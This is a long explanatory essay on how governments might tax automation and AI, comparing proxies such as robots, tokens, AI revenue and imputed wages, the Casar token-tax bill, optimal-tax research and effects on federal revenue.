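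AI companies hold the records, and outsiders often cannot reproduce them. Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer for its newest Claude models, so *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) had to send 7,991 requests to the company's own counting tool and subtract the tokens that the tool added to each message. An early draft subtracted eight tokens instead of seven, which made the count for every sentence one token too low.

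Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the counts, since the models run on those companies' computers. If that fails, tax authorities would charge a standard amount for each model, based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two methods. None of the three methods would work easily for a company that runs a freely available model on its own machines and buys no tokens.

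Supporters of token taxes also disagree about whose tokens to count. A spokesperson for Steyer told Bloomberg Government that the tax would apply to large corporate users and not consumers. Irwin and colleagues want the reverse, a tax on final consumption that exempts sales between businesses. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend the same in a Brookings article, to avoid discouraging businesses from using AI in production. With this exemption, a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay would pay the tax, while the depot could rent its label-reading AI tax-free. This may be a sensible consumption tax, but it would not count automation, because it exempts the businesses where AI replaces employees.

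### Revenue from AI sales

The simplest record is an AI company's sales ledger, which accountants already audit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that governments could take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. He called this a "token tax", but it would apply to revenue, so nobody would need to define a token.

AI revenue leaves out AI that a company builds for its own use, because nothing is sold. This revenue is also hard to isolate when AI is one feature of a larger product. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a $30 monthly subscription and raises the price to $35, AI revenue could be the extra $5, a larger share of the $35, or nothing if the company describes the increase as inflation.

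A tax on every sale can also count the same work twice. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software maker, which uses them in an AI service it sells for $150. Total AI revenue is $250, but value added cannot exceed $150, because the software maker's price already includes the cost of the tokens. The two companies would therefore pay less tax if they merged.

### A wage for the machine

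The Swiss tax scholar Xavier Oberson has suggested that the law assign a machine the salary a person would earn for the same work, and tax that salary. Bill Gates made a similar suggestion in a 2017 interview with Quartz. He said that if a worker does $50,000 worth of work in a factory, the government taxes that income, so it should charge a similar level of tax on a robot that does the same work.

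This proxy comes closest to measuring labor replaced. When the depot's machine replaces six label readers, the imputed wage is the $300,000 they used to cost. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, describes the price of a token as essentially the "wage paid for machine labor". At the depot, that wage would be the $200,000 a year the machine costs. As AI gets cheaper, the second figure falls with the price of computing while the first still follows human pay, so the gap between them widens.

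The employer's payroll records show the wages of the people it dismissed, but only for a while. A depot that opens next year with the same machine will never have employed label readers. Wamhoff and colleagues note that a new competitor could therefore escape a tax on replacing jobs that an established company has to pay. Lawmakers could instead list the kinds of work that people ought to do and tax any company that uses machines for that work. Wamhoff and colleagues think agreeing on such a list would be hard, especially as views about what machines should do keep changing.

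For older technology, the imputed wage doesn't reflect what a company would actually do without the technology. The order company in the previous section would need 150 more workers to handle its 10,000 daily orders without software. At $50,000 per worker, it would pay them $7.5 million, more than the $5 million it would pay its 100 actual workers. But the company would probably have turned away many of the orders instead of hiring 150 people.

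Applied to the depot, the five proxies give very different tax bills for the same lost jobs:

| Proxy and example rate | Tax if the depot buys the machine | Tax if it rents the AI online for $200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, any charge per robot | $0 | $0 |
| Data-center electricity, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $0 | $2,000, if a tenth of the fee pays for power at 10 cents |
| Tokens, 10% of their price | $0 | $20,000, or $0 if business use is exempt |
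| AI revenue, 3% | Depends on whether the sale of the machine counts as AI revenue | $6,000 |
| Imputed wage, 15.3% (the combined US payroll tax rate) | $45,900 | $45,900 |

### What surveys and usage records show

Direct counts of AI use could help a legislature choose among these proxies. In late 2025, Gallup's regular poll of a representative sample of US employees found that 12% used AI at work every day and 26% at least a few times a week, while 49% never used it. In the Census Bureau's representative survey of businesses at around the same time, only about 18% of firms reported using AI. Both surveys can be right, because most firms are small while Gallup's figures give more weight to large employers, and because some employees use chatbots without telling their managers.

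Neither figure separates automation from assistance. Anthropic attempts this by classifying samples of conversations with Claude as "automation", where the user hands over a whole task, or "augmentation", where the user and Claude work on it together. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026 classed 45% of conversations in the Claude app as automation and 52% as augmentation. A report four months earlier had put automation ahead, 49% to 47%, and found that it made up 77% of use by businesses that build Claude into their own software.

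These numbers are hard to reconcile with the survey by Bonney and colleagues, in which 66% of the firms that had adopted AI used it to augment workers' tasks and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. The main reason is that Anthropic classifies how users interact with Claude, not what happens to anyone's job. When a tourist tells Claude to translate a menu, Anthropic counts the translation as automated, although no translator lost any work.

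Much AI use is not work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and academic colleagues, reported that by June 2025, 73% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to the user's job. A token tax on those accounts would mostly tax help with homework, recipes and personal advice.

These sources would be more useful for checking a proxy than for replacing it. Surveys cover only a sample of companies, so they cannot produce a tax bill for each one. Usage data cover individual customers, but a tax on the "automated" part would depend on an AI company's private classification of its customers' conversations.

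### Equal taxes for people and machines

The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider instead aim for tax neutrality in their 2018 article "Should Robots Pay Taxes?". Under this principle, the tax system should not make a machine cheaper than a person who could do the same job at the same pre-tax cost. A legislature can pursue this goal without knowing automation's share of output, because it only has to compare the tax on a dollar spent on workers with the tax on a dollar spent on machines.

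To close the gap, Abbott and Bogenschneider suggested that governments could deny companies tax deductions for investment in automation, charge a levy when automation leads to layoffs, or raise the corporate tax rate. Irwin and colleagues compare such options by whether they depend on the use of automation and whether tax authorities could audit them. They rate the layoff levy and the denied deductions as usage-based but hard to audit, and the corporate tax as easy to audit but not usage-based. Any rule aimed at automation has to distinguish the depot's label-reading machine from its faster conveyor belt, and tax authorities can't do that from an ordinary invoice.

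Experts also disagree about how large the gap is. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years. Since 2025, US companies have had a permanent right to deduct the whole cost of such a machine in the year they buy it, even if they borrow the money and repay it over ten years. They can deduct the employee's salary only as they pay it.

Muresianu argues in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that the tax code does not favor automation, because companies deduct wages in full but must spread the cost of most long-lived assets over many years. That is true of deductions, but employers also owe payroll tax on wages and none on machines, so the tax system does favor short-lived equipment and software over workers.

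Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 and called for a tax on AI tokens as well as robots. Osmonbekov quotes Gates's complaint that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

South Korea took a small step toward neutrality in 2017, when it had more robots per factory worker than any other country, by reducing a tax break for automation. News reports called this the world's first robot tax, though it did not tax robots. Companies had been able to subtract between 3% and 7% of their spending on automation and other productivity-raising equipment from their corporate tax, depending on their size. The government cut these rates by up to two percentage points, so a company that bought eligible equipment for 10 billion won would have paid up to 200 million won more in tax.

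The South Korean government did not need to count robots, because companies that wanted the tax break had to show that their equipment qualified. Under a robot tax, companies would instead have an incentive to show that their equipment was not a robot. But a government can cut a tax break only until it reaches zero, and doing so would raise little from AI that companies rent instead of buying.

### Taking payment in shares

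In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, the law professors Sarah Polcz and Jeremy Bearer-Friend (2026) call for a tax that would make the public a "co-owner of AI". Bearer-Friend has suggested that AI companies pay in stock instead of cash, and warned on the podcast Tax Notes Talk that a few companies and investors are already accumulating vast wealth while displacing workers and creators.

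Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill along these lines. According to Wamhoff and colleagues, the largest AI companies would make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. The fund would hold an estimated $7 trillion, and each American would receive about $1,000 in the first year.

A tax paid in shares requires a list of companies, but no count of robots, tokens or lost jobs. The value of the public's stake would rise with everything investors expect an AI company to earn, including from products that replace no workers. The tax would miss the gains of companies that use AI without selling it, such as the depot. It suits a legislature that wants the public to share in AI companies' profits, but it cannot show how much of those profits came from automation.

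### The Casar bill

The House bill combines two proxies, AI tokens and revenue. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it on August 6, 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has the official purpose of taxing "artificial intelligence token usage" and setting up a Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in fields such as construction and child care.

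A summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, gives the formula. Each year, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large AI model would owe the larger of

token amount = 2% × fair market value of the tokens it processes

revenue amount = 3% × (payments for AI services + certain dealings with related companies)

Casar explained the choice in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, saying that a company that changed its definition of a token to lower its tax would still owe tax on its revenue.

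The revenue amount will usually be larger because the token rate is lower. The token amount exceeds it only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. For a company with $10 billion in AI revenue, the revenue amount would be $300 million. If the company processed tokens worth $12 billion, the token amount would be only $240 million, so it would owe the $300 million. If it gave away enough service that its tokens were worth $20 billion, it would instead owe the token amount of $400 million.

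In practice, the bill is mainly a revenue tax, with the token amount as a backstop for AI that companies use themselves, give away or sell cheaply. The backstop's scope depends on which tokens count. PRIA describes the base as tokens processed, while *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) refers to tokens that companies sell. Tokens that an AI company uses for its own research would count under the first description but not the second.

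The rates stay at 2% and 3% as long as U-4, a broad unemployment rate, is 5% or lower, and they rise as U-4 rises above that level. U-4 includes people who want a job but have given up looking because they believe none is available. Casar argues for this trigger on the grounds that the tax would grow along with the problem it is meant to solve.

However, U-4 does not record why people are out of work. A recession caused by a banking crisis would raise the tax on AI companies even if AI had eliminated no jobs. The trigger could also miss losses that AI did cause. If AI pushed a million office workers into lower-paid jobs or early retirement, U-4 might not rise at all. The trigger measures how much job creation the country needs better than it measures automation.

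Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues in the announcement from Casar's office that the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. This would be true only if AI sales also stayed low. At the lowest rate, the tax would raise $3 billion on every $100 billion of AI revenue, whether the AI replaced workers or helped them.

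The bill ties the tax directly to replaced labor in one case. A company that runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, would owe the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This would close part of the gap that Irwin and colleagues identified, but someone would have to decide why a company's payroll fell. If a law firm runs such a model and hires fewer paralegals the following year, the cause could be AI, a shortage of clients or both.

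The bill would also give BLS $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lost jobs, lower pay and shorter hours. The research could improve the evidence for a later law, but the tax formula would not use the results.

### Can the law define one robot or one token?

Holtz-Eakin objects that digital things can be divided and rearranged in endless ways, which makes a tax base hard to identify. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he told Bloomberg Government. According to Leddy, the Casar bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. That definition does not fix a token's size, so it does little to answer Holtz-Eakin's objection.

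Supporters reply that AI companies already count usage. An op-ed in The American Prospect, which Casar's office posted, points out that the companies track it to know what to charge their largest customers. Wamhoff and colleagues agree that billing records might make a token tax fairly easy to administer, but they warn that Congress would be taxing a measurement that private companies control and can change.

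Holtz-Eakin's objection is strong against a fixed charge per token, such as Steyer's. A company that made its tokens twice as long would halve its tax without changing its service. Legislators could avoid this by defining the unit themselves. Korinek and Lockwood mention a fee per thousand words or images, which no company could redefine. But that fee would not cover AI that produces neither, such as software that schedules delivery vans.

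The objection is much weaker against the Casar formula, which taxes the value of tokens. If tokens become twice as long, the company processes half as many and each is worth twice as much, so the tax stays the same. The remaining difficulty is valuing tokens that nobody buys, which is similar to problems tax authorities already face when related companies trade with each other.

Robots are harder to tax this way. A law could tax their purchase price instead of their number, so that the tax would be higher on a large welding arm than on a small packing arm, but it would still have to define which machines are robots. The international definition is clear but excludes the depot's label reader and every other machine without an arm.

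## The case that redistribution does not need the number

The $100,000 a year that the parcel depot saved with its label-reading machine becomes somebody's income or spending, whether the owner keeps it or customers get it through lower fees. Governments already tax income and spending, so many economists who study taxation think a government can share out the gains from automation without knowing which machine produced them.

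An income tax is based on each taxpayer's total income, so the tax office doesn't need to know whether the depot owner's extra $100,000 comes from the label-reading machine, a faster conveyor belt or higher land prices. Similarly, a program that tops up low incomes can support a former label reader who lost work and now earns little, without establishing whether AI, imports or illness is the reason.

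Some supporters of an automation dividend think citizens have a right to a share of what machines produce. An income tax can fund a dividend of any size, but a legislature that wanted the dividend to match automation's contribution would still need to estimate that contribution.

### Taxing spending and rents

If AI shrinks labor income, Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would rely mainly on consumption taxes. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to taxing wages and existing wealth at

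equivalent rate = consumption tax rate ÷ (1 + consumption tax rate)

A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. Under either policy, a worker who earns and spends $50,000 can buy goods with a pre-tax price of $40,000, and an owner who sells $1 million of shares and spends the money can buy goods with a pre-tax price of $800,000. A tax on wages alone would not reduce what the owner can buy.

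The consumption tax also leaves the return on investment unchanged. With this tax, $1,000 buys $800 of goods today. If the $1,000 is invested for a year at 5%, it buys $840 of goods, so the return is still 5%. A yearly tax on investment income would lower that return. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing the "normal" return, which is the minimum investors need in order to invest.

Anything an owner earns above the normal return is a rent. *The future of tax policy* (2026) lists land, spectrum rights, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits from AI as possible sources of rent. A government can tax rents heavily without reducing investment, because the owners would keep the asset in use even if they earned less from it.

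One way to do this is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately but not the interest on its loans. Suppose the rate is 25% and investors need a 5% return. A company buys a $1,000 machine that lasts a year. The deduction saves it $250 in tax, so it puts in $750 of its own money.

| | Machine earning the normal return | Machine earning a rent |
|---|---|---|
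| Receipts after a year | $1,050 | $1,500 |
| Tax at 25% | $262.50 | $375 |
| Amount the company keeps | $787.50 | $1,125 |
| Return on its $750 | 5% | 50% |

In the first case, the government gets back only its $250 with 5% interest. In the second, it also gets $112.50, a quarter of the $450 rent. The company's rate of return on each purchase is the same as it would be without the tax, so it has no reason to cancel either one. The tax authority needs to know what the company bought and sold, but not whether the machine replaced anyone.

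In practice, rents are difficult to isolate. The tax has to give relief for losses as fully as it taxes gains, which Korinek and Lockwood consider hard to implement. A high return can also be a reward for risk. If nine out of ten AI startups fail, the large profit of the tenth may be just enough to persuade investors to fund all ten.

### Why many economists would not tax the machine

The standard argument against taxing machines comes from "Optimal Taxation and Public Production", published in 1971 by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. The paper shows that if a government can tax pure profits and everything households buy and sell, including their labor, at whatever rates it likes, it should not tax what companies buy from each other. A tax on machines makes companies get less output from the same resources, and the government could achieve the same change in people's incomes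 through other taxes without that waste. Economists call this result production efficiency.

Suppose the depot's six readers can find other jobs that pay $300,000 in total. The machine then frees $300,000 of work at a cost of $200,000, and the economy gains $100,000 a year. A 60% tax on the machine would raise its cost to $320,000. The depot would keep its readers, the gain would disappear, and the government would collect nothing.

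The result in this example depends heavily on what the readers could produce in other jobs. If they could produce only $150,000 of work, the machine would still cost $200,000 but free only $150,000 of work. The economy would lose $50,000 even though the depot still saved $100,000. In a perfectly competitive labor market this could not happen, because the readers would accept lower pay and the depot would keep them. In real labor markets, taxes, minimum wages and slow job searches can keep the cost of employing people above what they could produce elsewhere.

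### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood argue that the best tax base changes in two stages as AI takes over more work. In Stage 1, machines do a growing part of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Labor taxes then raise a shrinking share of national income. A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of national income when the labor share is 60%, but only 9% when it is 30%. Whatever the tax rate, this revenue approaches zero as a share of national income as the capital share approaches 100%.

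Consumption taxes would become the main source of revenue in Stage 1, supplemented by taxes on rents. A tax on the normal return to capital could help where people evade consumption taxes or produce more at home. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on robots or computing power at this stage, and would exempt businesses from a token tax, to avoid discouraging investment.

In the hypothetical Stage 2, AI systems run companies by themselves and spend most of what they earn on more data centers and power plants. A consumption tax misses this spending because no person consumes the result. The government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, and Korinek and Lockwood compare choosing the rate to deciding how much to harvest. A higher rate lets people consume more today but leaves less capital to grow.

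In their simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. On $100 trillion of such capital, the tax would raise $4 trillion a year. The tax is heavier than it seems because it applies to the capital, not its income. If the capital earned 10% a year, the tax would take 40% of the earnings.

A robot tax that would be harmful in Stage 1 could therefore be useful in Stage 2. To know when to switch, a government would have to track the share of output that people consume, which the national accounts already record.

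The framework covers taxes only as a way to raise money. Korinek and Lockwood leave aside taxes meant to steer companies toward different technology or to correct harm that automation does to others. Most of the serious arguments for an automation tax are based on those two purposes.

### When other taxes cannot reach the people who lose

Production efficiency assumes that the government can compensate the losers in some other way. An income tax does this imprecisely, because it treats two people with the same income alike even if automation threatens only one of them. More generous payments to low earners also give some better-paid people a reason to work less.

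*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models this problem in an economy with routine workers, whose tasks robots can do, and non-routine workers. The government can observe people's incomes and spending and companies' use of robots. A robot tax slows the replacement of routine workers and so raises their wages, which reduces inequality before income tax.

In the 2020 revision, taxing robots is optimal temporarily, while the current generations of routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are still working. Younger people can train for something else. Once machines do all the routine work, a robot tax only makes production less efficient, because there are no routine wages left for it to raise. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast this with Bill Gates's proposal to use a robot tax to replace the tax revenue lost when jobs are automated. Gates's tax would raise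 the most revenue when automation was complete, when the optimal robot tax in their model is zero.

In their 2023 article "Robots, Trade, and Luddism", Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derived formulas for the best tax rate on robots. Using evidence on how robots had changed wages at different income levels, they estimated a rate between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, or $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot. A tax this small would change few decisions and raise little money. Costinot and Werning also showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows.

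Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, looked for the tax rates that would maximize long-run welfare in a model of the US economy where automation displaces unskilled workers. The best robot tax and the best tax on capital income were both zero, because these taxes discouraged investment too much. In the paper's July 2026 version, the best tax on capital income is small but no longer zero, while the best robot tax is still zero under the main assumptions.

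These results can be reconciled because Nakatani and Miyamoto compare economies that have finished adjusting, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues also follow workers during the adjustment. Together, the three models support at most a low robot tax for a generation.

### The gap between taxes on labor and taxes on machines

Another argument for a corrective tax is that the current tax system already distorts companies' choices. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective US tax rate at 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment. Effective rates combine the taxes and deductions that apply. The labor rate includes income and payroll taxes and accounts for employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance.

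As a rough illustration, suppose both tax rates are shares of what the depot pays. Its six label readers cost $300,000 and keep $223,500 after tax. If a machine's owner needs $280,000 after tax to rent it out, the depot would pay about $295,000 for the machine, so it would dismiss the readers to save about $5,000. Yet it would replace people who would do the work for $223,500 with a machine that takes $280,000 of resources to provide.

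Top tax rates are a poor guide to this gap. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists them as 37% on labor income, 21% on corporate income and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. The last two can apply to the same money. A company that earns $100 has $79 left after corporate tax, and a shareholder who pays 23.8% on that keeps about $60, so the combined rate is about 40%, slightly higher than the top rate on labor. Capital's advantage comes mostly from deductions and from how much of it people hold in tax-favored retirement accounts and charitable endowments.

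*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* uses a task model to study what would happen if the government removed the tax code's bias toward automation. Kleven and Zidar (2026) also use a task model in *Automation and Optimal Taxation*. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who wrote the first paper, estimate that replacing the US tax system of the 2010s with the best possible taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4.02% and workers' share of income by 0.78 percentage points. With about 160 million people at work, the employment gain is more than six million jobs. The gain in the labor share is modest, about an eighth of the 6.5-point fall that Eden and Gaggl measured between 1950 and 2013.

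With those taxes in place, automation would be at the right level and would not need its own tax. An automation tax becomes useful only if Congress cannot make the full change. Acemoglu and colleagues found that more modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14–1.96%, and that adding an automation tax would then make the economy more efficient.

Companies automate some tasks where the machine is barely cheaper than a person, which displaces workers and saves almost nothing. But adding machinery for tasks that machines already do raises the demand for labor in the remaining tasks. The best automation tax would therefore apply to a depot's label reader but not to its faster conveyor belt. Equalizing the taxes on labor and capital is easier, because tax authorities only have to know what class of asset a company bought.

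If officials cannot tell the two machines apart, they have to tax both at one rate. In *Optimal Taxation of Indistinguishable Activities*, Goldin, Koehne and Lawson (2026) studied a similar problem with air travel, which can be for business or pleasure, and found that the best common tax deduction depends on how strongly each kind of spending responds to it. By the same logic, a single tax on all equipment would make more sense if it mainly discouraged label readers rather than conveyor belts. Legislators would need evidence on those two responses, but not on how much output either machine accounts for.

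In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review), the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes a low tax on AI tokens to offset the payroll contributions that companies owe only for workers. He also suggests a tax credit for training, with a third of it usable in each year that the worker stays employed. Payroll records would be enough to administer the credit.

### When companies ignore the customers they take from each other

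Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that even a neutral tax system would leave companies with a reason to automate too much. Workers are also customers, so they spend less when a company dismisses them. That company keeps the whole saving, but most of the lost sales fall on other companies.

In their model, the spending that an industry loses for each automated job is

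lost spending = share of pay spent on the industry's output × (1 − share of lost pay replaced) × wage

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate their results with workers who spend half their pay on the industry's output and replace 30% of lost pay through new jobs or benefits. At a wage of $50,000, each automated job then costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $17,500 in sales. If the industry has seven identical depots and a machine does the job for $15,000, the depot that automates saves $35,000 and loses only a seventh of those sales, or $2,500. Its six competitors lose the other $15,000.

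Each further task is harder to automate. Suppose the extra cost of fitting in a machine rises steadily from zero for the first task to $50,000 for the last. A depot keeps automating until this cost reaches its private gain of $32,500, which happens at 65% of tasks. If the seven depots could act as one, they would count the full $17,500 of lost sales and stop at 35%. Automation would add about $3,060 per original employee to profit at 35%, but only about $810 at 65%. The owners are worse off too, but no depot would gain by holding back alone.

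Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax equal to the harm each company does to the others, here $15,000 per automated job. In their model, a tax on profits would not deter automation. If automating a task adds $1,000 to profit, it still adds $790 after a 21% tax, so the company goes ahead. Korinek and Lockwood find a tax on rents attractive because it also leaves companies' decisions unchanged. That is ideal when the decisions are good, but such a tax cannot correct bad ones. A universal basic income also fails to deter automation, because it raises a company's sales by the same amount however much the company automates.

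The March 2026 version stated that "only" an automation tax could correct the problem. A November revision dropped "only" and stated that other remedies do not necessarily eliminate the excess. This weaker claim is more accurate, since retraining and better benefits directly reduce the lost spending.

The result depends mostly on how much of their lost pay workers replace. If they replace all of it, the excess disappears. If they move to better-paid jobs, companies automate too little and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings in the past, which supports a replacement rate below 100% for those workers. But new spending can also come from elsewhere. Customers who pay less for parcels can buy other things, owners can spend or invest their profits, and a central bank can cut interest rates when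 demand is weak. When an extension of the model lets owners spend some of their income, the excess shrinks but does not disappear.

The mechanism is plausible for a sudden wave of layoffs in a weak economy, but less convincing as a permanent reason to tax automation. The illustrative $15,000 should not guide a real tax, because few industries get half of their workers' pay back as sales. A government would have to estimate the lost spending per job to set the rate, and it would have to know how many jobs each company had automated to collect the tax.

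### What each proposal has to measure

The proposals require quite different facts:

| Proposal | Fact needed | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax and income support | What each person earns | Total income |
| Consumption tax | Sales to households, or income minus saving | Total spending |
| Cash-flow tax on rents | What each company buys and sells | Total income |
| Equal taxes on labor and capital, as in Acemoglu and colleagues | Whether a company paid for labor, equipment or software | Asset's class |
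| Temporary robot tax, as in Guerreiro and colleagues | Robots in use, and their effect on routine wages | Asset's class, plus research on displacement |
| Stage 2 capital tax, as in Korinek and Lockwood | Capital that AI systems control | Asset's class |
| Automation tax alongside modest reforms, as in Acemoglu and colleagues | Which machines take over people's tasks | Displacement |
| Tax on lost demand, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Jobs each company automated, and spending lost per job | Displacement |
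| Dividend equal to automation's part of growth | How much growth automation caused | Attributed share of output |

Only the dividend in the last row requires measuring automation's share of output. Counting displaced jobs is also difficult, but it is a narrower task, and the studies of robots and local labor markets have made progress on it.

### What happens to revenue if income moves to capital

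The simplest proposals still have to raise enough money. Estimates of how much US federal revenue depends on labor vary with the definition. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, counts all individual and payroll taxes, which supplied 84% of revenue in 2024. Individual taxes also fall on business and investment income, so Korinek and Lockwood subtract that part, about a fifth of individual income tax, and get three-quarters. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a later RAND brief, puts labor's share at two-thirds.

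Wenger reports that AI could displace 10–15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, and that highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers would lose the most. The effect on tax revenue depends on whether those workers find new jobs and on how companies price AI. If a few sellers charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages turn into profit. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would then have to roughly double to raise as much as the taxes on the labor that AI replaced. If competition pushes the price of AI down to its cost, there is little profit to tax, and falling prices could shrink revenue further.

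Economic growth could offset these losses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, includes an extreme scenario in which the labor share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that total labor income in this scenario would still be about the same as without AI, because GDP would be 32.4% higher.

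The table applies the effective rates of 25.5% to all labor income and 5% to all capital income. This is only an illustration, because the 5% rate covers only software and equipment.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Same fall in labor share, no extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132.4 | 100 |
| Labor income | 60 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| Capital income | 40 | 72.6 | 54.8 |
| Revenue | 17.3 | 18.9 | 14.3 |
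| Revenue as a share of GDP | 17.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

In the extreme scenario, revenue rises by 9% while GDP rises by 32%. Without the extra growth, revenue falls by about 18%. This difference explains much of the disagreement about whether AI threatens the tax base. ITIF (2026), a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, calculated that the labor share would have to fall sharply before revenue declined. If GDP grows by 5% in a year, for example, the labor share can drop from 57% to 54.3% before labor income shrinks. The calculation is correct in dollars, but government salaries, pensions and health care tend to become more expensive as the economy grows, so revenue that falls as a share of GDP can still leave a budget shortfall.

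*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how AI could affect federal debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% in three decades. If AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector and everyone shared the gains, debt would be 39 points lower. Only two of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while thirty come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this slower growth in spending, since retirees, for instance, would fall behind workers.

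*AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center article by Gordon and Patel, emphasizes another of the scenarios, in which AI eliminates many jobs and all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital. Debt is lowest in this scenario, at about 126% of GDP. But the scenario also assumes twice as much extra productivity growth as the others, so it doesn't show that moving income to capital helps the budget. Doubling the extra growth lowered debt by only about 10 percentage points, partly because the government taxes capital income lightly. If it taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would end up below today's 101%.

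Gordon and Patel conclude that taxing capital income more effectively would do more for the budget than a special tax on AI. A special tax could do little to slow automation while still raising steady revenue, because a rate high enough to slow automation would shrink the tax base. Their argument about revenue is strong, but it does not rebut Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. If those two are right about the lost demand, their tax would be worth having even if it raised no money.

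## Can the data tell automation from ordinary substitution?

To pay a dividend equal to automation's share of growth, a government would have to separate the effects of automation from those of companies' ordinary response to prices. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the rental price of machines, and companies end up with 12% more machines per worker. Part of this increase would have happened even if technology hadn't changed, because machines became cheaper relative to workers. The rest came from new technology that favors machines, such as a robot that does work only people could do before.

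The split depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labor. If σ is 0.5, the price change explains 5 points of the 12% increase, which leaves 7 for technology. If σ is 1.2, the price change explains all 12%. Economists need to know σ to measure technology's part, but they cannot estimate σ from the same data without assuming something about technology.

### One history fits many values of σ

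Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that even a complete record of an economy's output, inputs and prices does not reveal the elasticity of substitution, σ. Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, quote the 1978 conclusion that the same record could come from a production function with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias". Technical change is biased if it changes the productivity of capital relative to that of labor.

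The most common production function with a constant σ illustrates the problem. In it,

capital share ÷ labor share = [(B × capital) ÷ (A × labor)]^((σ − 1)/σ)

where B is the productivity of a unit of capital and A is the productivity of a unit of labor.

Suppose that over several decades capital per worker doubles and the capital share rises from 0.35 to 0.42. The ratio of the capital share to the labor share then rises by 34%, from 0.54 to 0.72. If technical change was unbiased, the extra capital must have caused the whole rise. That requires 2^((σ − 1)/σ) = 1.34, so σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is about 1.75. In this explanation, machines became cheaper relative to wages and companies bought more of them.

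If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and doubling capital per worker would have halved the ratio of the shares, lowering the capital share to 0.21. For it to reach 0.42 instead, B/A must have fallen by about 63%. In this case, the extra capital raised workers' share of income, and technology more than reversed that gain by moving 21% of national income to the owners of capital.

The data are the same in both stories. Other values of σ fit them equally well:

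| σ | Capital share if B/A had not changed | Part of the final 42% due to technology (points) | Required change in B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 32 | −56% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 21 | −63% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 13 | −75% |
| 1.25 | 38% | 4 | +120% |
| 1.75 | 42% | 0 | none |

A tax on the income that technology had shifted to capital would raise nothing if σ were 1.75, but would apply to almost a third of national income if σ were 0.3.

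More years of data do not help. For any σ except 1, an economist can calculate both productivities in every year:

B = (output ÷ capital) × (capital share)^(σ/(σ − 1))

A = (output ÷ labor) × (labor share)^(σ/(σ − 1))

These values reproduce that year's output and income shares exactly. Each further year adds two facts, output and the capital share, but also two unknowns, A and B. (A σ of exactly 1 doesn't fit the example, because this production function would then keep the shares constant.)

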